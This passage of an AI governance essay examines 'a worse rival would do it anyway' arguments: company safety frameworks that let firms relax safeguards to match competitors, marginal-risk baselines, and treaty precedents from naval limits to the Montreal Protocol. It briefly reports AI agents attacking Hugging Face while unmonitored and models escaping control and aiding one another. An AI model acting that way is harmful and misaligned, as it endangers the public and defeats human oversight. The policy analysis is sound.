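
Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George turns it down, it will go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more eagerly. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

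Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He believed people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from their responsibility for what they fail to stop others doing. If George must give up his deepest convictions whenever somebody worse is waiting to take his place, other people's plans will decide how he lives. But Williams also thought results sometimes mattered. In a companion case, a traveller can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought he probably should.

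Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a weapons scientist whose replacement would be equally zealous. Glover was readier than Williams to judge actions by their results, but he thought people used the excuse in his title too freely. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but the villagers still lose all their beans. Glover concluded that a person who contributes a tiny part of a large harm is still responsible for that part.

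Judges have used a similar argument in climate cases. In 2018 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected the Dutch government's defence that the country's emissions were too small to matter. The court said that if this defence worked, every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Preston relied on this case in his judgment.

The beans example doesn't fully resolve George's case, because somebody else would do the whole job if he refused. A better reply is to question the facts. If George takes the post, the enthusiastic chemist may find another weapons job, so that two chemists are at work instead of one. George may also get used to the research, or lose the job for working too slowly. And if reluctant chemists always accept for fear of someone worse, the laboratory will never have trouble recruiting. For similar reasons, approving a careful AI developer may add a dangerous system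 without removing another.

Williams's argument is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to work for an AI company than to a regulator. A regulator has no private convictions to protect, and its job is to keep other people safe. If a regulator had good evidence that refusing a model would lead to more deaths, it would struggle to defend the refusal by saying that someone else would be to blame.

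### What would an AI developer have to show?

The export test would work almost unchanged for the claim that an equally dangerous AI model is already available. A developer would have to name that model and show that the people reviewers are worried about, such as criminal hackers, can use it. Reviewers would compare the two models on the particular ability that makes the new one dangerous, rather than rely on general exam scores. They would also have to compare the safeguards, because a model that refuses to help attackers is no substitute for one that helps them.

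The available quantity would depend on how people get the existing model. If anyone can download it, copies are practically unlimited, although users still need computers to run them. If it runs only on the developer's machines, the supply depends on how many chips the developer has and which customers it accepts. If the existing model had only a few hundred users in one country, that wouldn't show that releasing the new model worldwide adds no danger.

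Even a successful claim should cover only the danger it concerns. Suppose a developer shows that criminals can already download an equally good hacking model. If reviewers also fear that the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would still need separate evidence about that danger. The etching-machine decision likewise covered only one class of equipment.

Most claims about rival states would fail the export test, because they concern systems that don't exist yet. The test may be too strict, since a rival three months from finishing a model matters even though nobody can buy that model yet. But officials who had to guess at secret Soviet missile production vastly overestimated it, so a developer's unsupported forecast shouldn't be enough. Reviewers could require a forecast to include a date, a probability and evidence that approval would change what the rival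 does. They could revisit the decision if the forecast proved wrong, as American export officials can when foreign supply changes.

Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether a substitute exists. In export control, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether a product is available abroad, and the president decides whether security justifies restricting it anyway. An AI regulator could separate these decisions too, so that officials who found no real substitute couldn't be told to claim there was one for political reasons. An exporter can't rule on its own claim, but some AI companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones.

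## What happened when AI companies tied their safeguards to those of competitors?

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need. Under some frameworks, the company can relax its safeguards without outside approval if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

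Thirteen organisations had a framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of them had clauses comparing the risk of their own models with that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. No company appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy on the same reasoning, although by its own account no competitor had yet forced it to choose.

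### Compared with what?

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a team of novices attempts a dangerous laboratory procedure and succeeds 21 percent of the time with the help of a new model. That figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Added by the new model |
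|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 16 points |
| AI available at an earlier date | 8% | 13 points |
| The developer's previous model | 18% | 3 points |
| A competitor's model | 20% | 1 point |

Depending on the baseline, a developer could truthfully say the same model quadruples the novices' chances or hardly changes them. Chen and Alaga's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) distinguishes such baselines.

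Companies and researchers compare models with different baselines. In their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. British government researchers tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and compared it with the previous version.

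The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, describes a choice between a fixed baseline and a moving one. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead. It also doesn't account for changes in the world. If anyone can already download a model that gives novices a 20 percent success rate, refusing a slightly better one won't bring that rate back down to the 8 percent of an earlier year.

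A moving baseline avoids that mistake but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 percent and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Each release looks only slightly riskier than the last, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 percent. Reviewers therefore need a fixed baseline to see how far the danger has grown and a moving one to see how much a single decision would change it.

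Other industries also compare risks, but usually to stop safety from falling. A common principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel, because if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision, while AI companies apply their clauses themselves.

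### How Anthropic's exception became its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

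In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader, and it kept the new wording in May 2025. Anthropic now said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and so created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case. It would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The new clause did not require a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments first.

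The clause was still an exception to a strict rule. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 replaced that rule in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

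Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that July, explains the change. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make biological weapons, but it won't promise to meet all the industry-wide recommendations alone.

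Three commitments depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI probably caused.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead |
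| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay as needed to be at least as careful as those competitors |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Amodei later proposed that American companies slow down together, in an attempt to deal with the same problem by agreement.

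The new policy also changes which way uncertainty about competitors counts, from keeping the safeguards to going ahead. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a competitor was going ahead without them. Under the 2026 version, it has to delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

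Critics objected less to the reasoning than to Anthropic not doing what it had led people to expect. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on other companies from the start, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The criticism seems fair, because people who relied on the original promise had no reason to expect Anthropic to withdraw it over a situation that hadn't happened.

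In return, Anthropic promised to be more open about its reasoning. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The old policy was close to a safety-only standard, and the new one is a balancing standard that the developer applies to itself. If Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe how much the comparison mattered, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to bring about regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to protect the company's public mission.

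Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of that risk may be avoidable if competitors are hurrying to catch up with Anthropic or copying its models.

### The other companies' clauses

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a model with a dangerous ability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, but the clause's conditions are stricter than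 those in Anthropic's 2025 version.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did nearly the opposite of using the clause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous for cybersecurity, it stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said it would revise the framework. It was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the model the highest danger rating. So a company in a close race can accept some delay without waiting for its competitors, though a few weeks' delay is much easier to accept than the open-ended one Anthropic fears.

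Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025, but still said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. It also said it might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

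Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison with competitors in its definition of danger, so it needs no separate exception for them. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical, because neither is necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that Meta doesn't explain clearly how it applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon also measure what their models add to existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

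Outsiders would probably know if OpenAI had used its clause, because it promised to announce doing so. Meta makes the comparison while deciding whether a model is dangerous at all, so it could reach the same result without announcing anything. The lack of any public case is therefore better evidence about OpenAI than about Meta.

### When a safeguard protects nobody

The companies have a reasonable argument. If criminals can get the same help from an unguarded model, a guard on another model may not stop them. The share of attackers that a safeguard stops is

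share stopped = *e* × (1 − *r*)

where *e* is the share it would stop if no other model existed, and *r* is the share who would find and use the unguarded model instead. In the next table, 100 criminals want help and *e* is 90 percent.

| Criminals who would use the unguarded model | Criminals who get help if the company keeps its safeguard | Criminals the safeguard stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
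| 30 | 37 | 63 |
| 90 | 91 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the companies are right that the safeguard does nothing against these criminals, but it still uses resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Safeguards can also disrupt honest customers' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a company could drop a safeguard that does nothing, it would have more resources for those that help.

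But an equally capable unguarded model isn't enough to put a company in the bottom row, because *r* depends on what the criminals do. Some may not know that the other model exists or how capable it is. Some may find it hard to use, especially if they have to download it and run it on their own computers. If only 30 of them would switch, the safeguard on the better-known model still stops 63.

Even if every criminal can switch models, a second unguarded model may help them, because the two may have different strengths. A criminal could use one for the part of a plan that the other does badly. Williams and colleagues think two such models together would probably be more useful than one. They also question, less strongly, whether criminals would know about the other model and find it easy to switch.

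### Three things a company has to establish

Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to show that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would show these things.

Companies have trouble judging the abilities of their own models, let alone a competitor's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without being sure the model had passed the threshold that required them. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). To judge a competitor's model,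 a company may have to rely on press releases and on test results that aren't comparable with its own.

A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess, because some are secret and others don't show in the model's answers. Companies can miss faults even in their own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A competitor could hardly have assessed those safeguards more accurately.

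OpenAI's framework refers to a "meaningful" increase in total risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy refers to a "small" one. Somebody would have to turn those words into a limit, then work out which safeguards a company could relax, and by how much, without exceeding it.

A mistake by one company can also spread. Suppose six companies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that they can safely relax a safeguard. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one company will make this mistake. The others could then point to a real competitor with weak safeguards to justify relaxing their own. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a company saves money by judging its own safeguards to be strong and its competitors' to be weak.

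### Why accidents add up

The argument about criminals who switch models doesn't apply to accidents. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't go looking for the least safe one. If a company with 100 million users removes a safeguard against such advice, it exposes all of them, even if a competitor with 10 million users removed the same safeguard last year. Williams and colleagues cite chatbots that encourage delusions or assist suicide attempts, whose harm probably grows with the number of users.

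Loss of control adds up in a similar way. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. With ten such models, it is 9.6 percent. These figures assume that the models fail independently. The chance would be lower if they tended to fail together, and it could be higher if escaped models helped one another, such as by exchanging code. Either way, a company's carelessness is still harmful when a competitor is careless too. The competitor clauses make the most sense for misuse, where the attacker needs only one model and can choose which to use.

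### How standards could fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every company assesses its competitors perfectly. In a sudden fall, one company drops a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. In a gradual fall, each company makes a small change that looks harmless, and nobody tracks the total. Both are predictions, and neither depends on any company acting in bad faith.

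OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would limit a sudden fall in safeguards. If every company made and kept that promise, none would drop below the careless company that lowered its safeguards first. But they could all end up only slightly more protective than that company, which may not be enough.

The companies have some reasons not to use their clauses. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that publicly weakened its protections could lose that reputation. It might also face lawsuits. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger and then removed its protection would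 also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

European rules only partly settle whether companies may make these comparisons. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. It treats security measures, which protect a model from theft, separately from safety measures, which limit the harm the model does in use. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let a company compare its security risks with those of openly available models, but that it is less clear whether the company may do the same for safety risks.

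There is a good reason to treat security against theft differently from other safety measures. If anyone can legally download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another, so expensive security protects little. A safety measure can still protect a company's own users from accidents when a model without it is available elsewhere. But the argument for weaker security works only if the open model is as capable, which the company also has to judge.

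### If an outside reviewer applied the clause

An outside reviewer wouldn't save money by finding that a company's competitor was careless. With access to every developer's models, the reviewer could also run the same tests on each and inspect safeguards that the companies hide from one another. It could keep a fixed baseline and add up the effects of all its decisions, so that it noticed if safeguards were gradually weakening.

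Anthropic can't make OpenAI improve its safeguards, but a reviewer with authority over both can order whichever company is careless to improve, rather than let the careful one weaken its safeguards. There would be little need for a competitor clause among companies that answer to the same reviewer, except perhaps for a model that anyone can already download, because nobody can recall the copies.

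Official permission could also do more damage than a company's own decision. If a reviewer let one developer drop a safeguard because a competitor lacked it, every other developer could ask for the same, and the reviewer would find it hard to refuse them fairly. The reviewer could reduce this risk by limiting each permission to a particular safeguard and a fixed period, much as American export officials limit theirs to particular goods and quantities.

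Outside reviewers have had much less power so far. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewer publishes an opinion, but Anthropic decides what to do. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

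According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has proposed a government evaluator that couldn't block a release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. Only an evaluator with that power could make a careless company raise its safeguards to the level of a more careful competitor's.

Even a powerful reviewer would have no authority over a developer in a country outside the system, so it couldn't order improvements. It would also have to judge that developer's models and safeguards from a distance, as companies now judge one another's. The strongest remaining case for a competitor clause would therefore involve the developers the reviewer knew least about.

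## How have treaties dealt with rivals outside them and with benefits their members would lose?

A developer's claim about what a rival would build would become weaker once the rival joined the same international reviewing body. Suppose the United States and China are both members, and an American developer asks for approval, arguing that a Chinese company would otherwise build a more dangerous model. The reviewers can reply that the Chinese company needs their approval too. In the earlier formula, *s* was a forecast of whether a rival would build its system after a refusal, but when the rival is a member, *s* depends mostly on the reviewers' own decisions.

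If they accepted the American argument, the Chinese company could repeat it. Each developer could cite the other's coming approval as a reason for its own, and both would get it. Approving both models, at the earlier risks of 2 percent for one and 6 percent for the other, creates a total risk of 7.9 percent, while refusing both creates none if both companies obey.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the Chinese company would secretly go ahead after a refusal, and that approving the American model would certainly prevent this. Even then, approval would lower the total risk only if the American model's own risk were below 0.3 percent. Suspected cheating is therefore a much better reason to inspect the Chinese company than to approve the American model.

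The claim still applies to countries that never join. Governments that see falling behind as a danger in itself will want to know what a treaty lets them do if an outsider goes ahead. Negotiators faced this problem with battleships in the 1930s and with ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s, and they chose opposite solutions.

### Permission to build bigger battleships

In the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States, Britain and Japan limited the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy didn't accept those limits. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, let a member exceed its own limit if it thought new ships built by a country outside the limits materially affected its national security. The member had to tell the others by how much and why, but it didn't need proof or anyone's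 permission. The other members could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

Time reports that Britain used the clause in July 1936 because Germany was building a navy that the Treaty of Versailles forbade. This let Britain keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers. Japan wanted to respond by keeping extra submarines rather than extra destroyers, and the United States objected. State Department records show that American officials suggested Japan use the clause itself. *Naval Freedom*, on Papers Past, reports that Japan did so and kept 15,000 tons of old submarines.

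Japan refused to sign the next agreement, the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which limited the size of individual ships. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. But the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any country that had signed the earlier Washington treaty, including Japan, failed to accept 14 inches by April 1937. According to a State Department telegram, the British planned to tell the Japanese government that it had to decide whether to be the only government opposing the limit. Japan didn't accept, and the limit rose. The other countries could apply this clause without knowing what Japan was building, because they could see that it hadn't agreed.

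The rule on tonnage was harder to apply. Under Article 25, members could exceed the limit if an outsider had authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke it. Before going ahead, a member had to announce its plans and reasons, then consult the others for up to three months about keeping the increase small.

By early 1938 there were rumours of 43,000-ton Japanese battleships. In February the British, French and American governments each sent Japan a note asking for explicit assurances that the reports were false. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the reports had been "persistent and cumulative" (Hansard, 1938). The wording quoted in a chronology on ibiblio was that, without such assurances, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic". Japan refused to give the assurances.

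American officials privately doubted that this was enough. Moffat, a senior State Department official, recorded in a memorandum that Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the naval talks, thought the United States couldn't certify that Japan had built or even authorised such ships. Davis preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances but applied only to the current year's building programme. The US Navy preferred Article 25, which would lift the size limits for the rest of the treaty's life. On 8 March the secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), told the embassy in London, in a telegram that President Roosevelt approved, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limit.

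Within days Hull agreed to use Article 25 anyway, as long as the governments explained that Japan's silence left them no choice but to accept the reports. Britain cited the reports when it announced the decision, according to a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand. France would exceed the limit only if another European country did so first, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past.

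The consultation kept the increase down. Hull had wanted no upper limit on the size of ships or guns. On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons, which the British navy minister called the lowest figure they could all accept (Hansard). He promised that Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar agreement the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to the official record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

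| Battleship | Standard displacement (tons) | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit of the 1936 treaty | 35,000 | 14 inches, then 16 |
| Britain's promise of June 1938 | 40,000 | 16 inches |
| Rumoured Japanese ships | 43,000 | – |
| New limit of June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 inches |
| Japan's *Yamato* and *Musashi* | about 63,000 | 18.1 inches |

The suspicion was correct, and the rumours had underestimated the ships by about a third. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937 and the *Musashi* on 29 March 1938, days before the notes using Article 25 became public. Yet on 1 April Japanese naval circles told a news agency that other countries' larger ships would force Japan to build bigger ones. An AI developer working in secret could likewise present its project as a response to the approval of someone else's model.

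Each government had judged the claim for itself and had treated a refusal to answer questions as proof. A limit survived, but it rose by 29 percent for every member because of one outsider. War broke out in 1939, so nobody learned whether the new limit would have lasted. American aircraft, rather than bigger battleships, sank both of the Japanese battleships.

An escalator clause for AI would let members approve riskier models once an outsider had built one. This makes less sense than it did for battleships, because a larger American battleship mainly endangered America's enemies and so could restore the balance, while an American model that might escape control also endangers Americans, adding to the danger from the outsider's model. Such a clause would be easier to justify if it let members use more capable models for defence while keeping the same limit on risk.

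### A trade ban against outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol set limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty. They responded by restricting trade with those countries rather than letting members produce more. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that hadn't joined could escape the trade ban if a meeting of the members found that it was obeying the limits.

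This meant officials only had to know whether a foreign factory's government had joined the treaty or was following its rules, rather than forecast how much the factory would produce after a refusal. It also meant that a country that stayed out to protect its industry could lose both its supplies and its customers.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its ban on trade with non-members was only part of the reason. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet most of the limits, and a fund paid for by richer members covered much of the cost. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Chemical companies had also found substitutes. But the ban removed the usual advantage of staying outside the treaty without allowing any country to pollute more.

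A trade ban works best if members control something outsiders need, which for AI might be chips. It also helps if the harm builds up gradually. One country's refrigerators couldn't destroy the ozone layer before the ban had time to work, but one sufficiently dangerous AI system might cause a catastrophe on its own. If the United States or China stayed out, the members would be trying to isolate one of the two countries best able to manage without them.

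### Strawberries and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol also had to deal with benefits its own members would lose. Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Developed countries had to end production and imports by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Both could ask for "critical use" exemptions.

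A government asking for an exemption had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show efforts to find one. An international committee of experts reviewed each request and could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information. The members then decided at their annual meeting. In a 2024 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, they described the committee's work as "science-based, independent and robust" and said all members should strive to respect its results.

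The figures below come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | about 16,050 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The only request for 2025 was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. Requests had fallen by more than 99.9 percent in 20 years.

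At first, though, the exemptions nearly cancelled the ban. The United States got permission to use, in 2005, 37 percent of its 1991 level, according to the American government summary *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. That was about 9,400 tonnes, more than half of all the exemptions in the world. In 2004, when the gas was still legal, the limit on American production and imports had been 30 percent. American farmers could therefore use more in the first year of the ban than the previous year's limit, partly by drawing on old stocks. The members had needed an extra meeting in 2004 to settle the requests.

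The experts rarely refused much, and in the years in the table, members approved between 75 and 100 percent of what governments requested. Approved amounts fell mostly because governments asked for less as farmers adopted alternatives. But governments had to apply again for each new period, explain why the alternatives still didn't work, and avoid increasing their use of the chemical except in unforeseen circumstances. A permanent exemption would have given farmers less reason to change.

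The methyl bromide that governments didn't have to justify has been harder to reduce. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* says that treatments to keep pests out of traded goods are exempt from the ban, though countries must report them. That use stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for much of the past two decades. The lack of review is one possible reason, but good alternatives may also be harder to find for a shipload of timber than for a strawberry field. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel suspects that countries hold about 1,000 tonnes of old stocks, but only those asking for an exemption have to report what they have. If reviewers exempted an AI model for one use, they would similarly need to know who already had copies and what else people were doing with them.

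### DDT against malaria

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, restricted the insecticide DDT. Some environmental groups had wanted to end its use completely by 2007. Hundreds of doctors and scientists objected that people in poor countries would die of malaria if governments could no longer spray DDT inside houses against mosquitoes.

In 1996 South Africa's government switched from DDT to other insecticides, and a type of mosquito that could survive them returned. Reported malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year, and cases fell by more than half in 2001, though new medicines also helped.

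The treaty banned DDT in farming but let countries keep it for controlling disease. A government joins a public register simply by notifying the treaty's secretariat. Registered governments must follow World Health Organization guidance, use DDT only where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative, and report every three years on how much they used and why. At least every three years, the members also review whether the world still needs DDT, with advice from the World Health Organization.

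Governments therefore judge their own need without prior approval. This is much looser than the methyl bromide procedure, and some countries have failed to send their reports. Even so, the exception hasn't made the rule ineffective. World use fell by about a third between 2001 and 2014, from roughly 5,100 to 3,500 tonnes a year, and most of that use was in India. A country also gains little by exaggerating its malaria problem to buy an insecticide it can't legally spray on crops.

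Unlike the American decision on RotaShield, this treaty took into account the people in poor countries who would have suffered from a ban. It protected a particular use, so negotiators didn't have to decide whether DDT's total benefits outweighed its total harm. An AI treaty could protect medical research in the same way. But a general-purpose model in a hospital can also write code or design a pathogen, so the exemption would have to name the purpose and also control who had access to the model and what they could do with it.

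### North Korea's notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no escalator clause, so a member without nuclear weapons that wants to build one because its neighbour has must first leave the treaty. Article X lets it leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. The withdrawal takes effect whether or not they accept the explanation, although the Council can impose sanctions under its general powers.

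North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it nuclear power plants. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see two more sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, blaming American and South Korean military exercises and accusing the inspectors of bias. American diplomats used the notice period to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

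That agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on another route to a bomb. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, and cited threats from the United States. The other members never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

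The state making the claim was thus its only judge, and its evidence was its own account of the threat. Even so, no other member left in the treaty's first 55 years. Most members either never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. Leaving also announces that a state is free to build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or an attack. An escalator clause is easier to use than withdrawal because it lets a state respond to a rival while remaining a member in good standing.

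The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered members peaceful nuclear technology so that they wouldn't have to give up its benefits. In 2008, the main supplier countries weakened this incentive to join by agreeing to let India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined, buy reactors and fuel for civilian use. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, an outsider could trade freely only if it followed the same limits as the members.

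### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows from many earlier treaties, including the nuclear one. The United States and China would lead the agreement and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The treaty would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

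Its main rule depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, unless officials grant an exemption |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict this before training. Members would also ban research that could make AI much more capable. Otherwise, Scher and colleagues say, better methods would each year cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's number.

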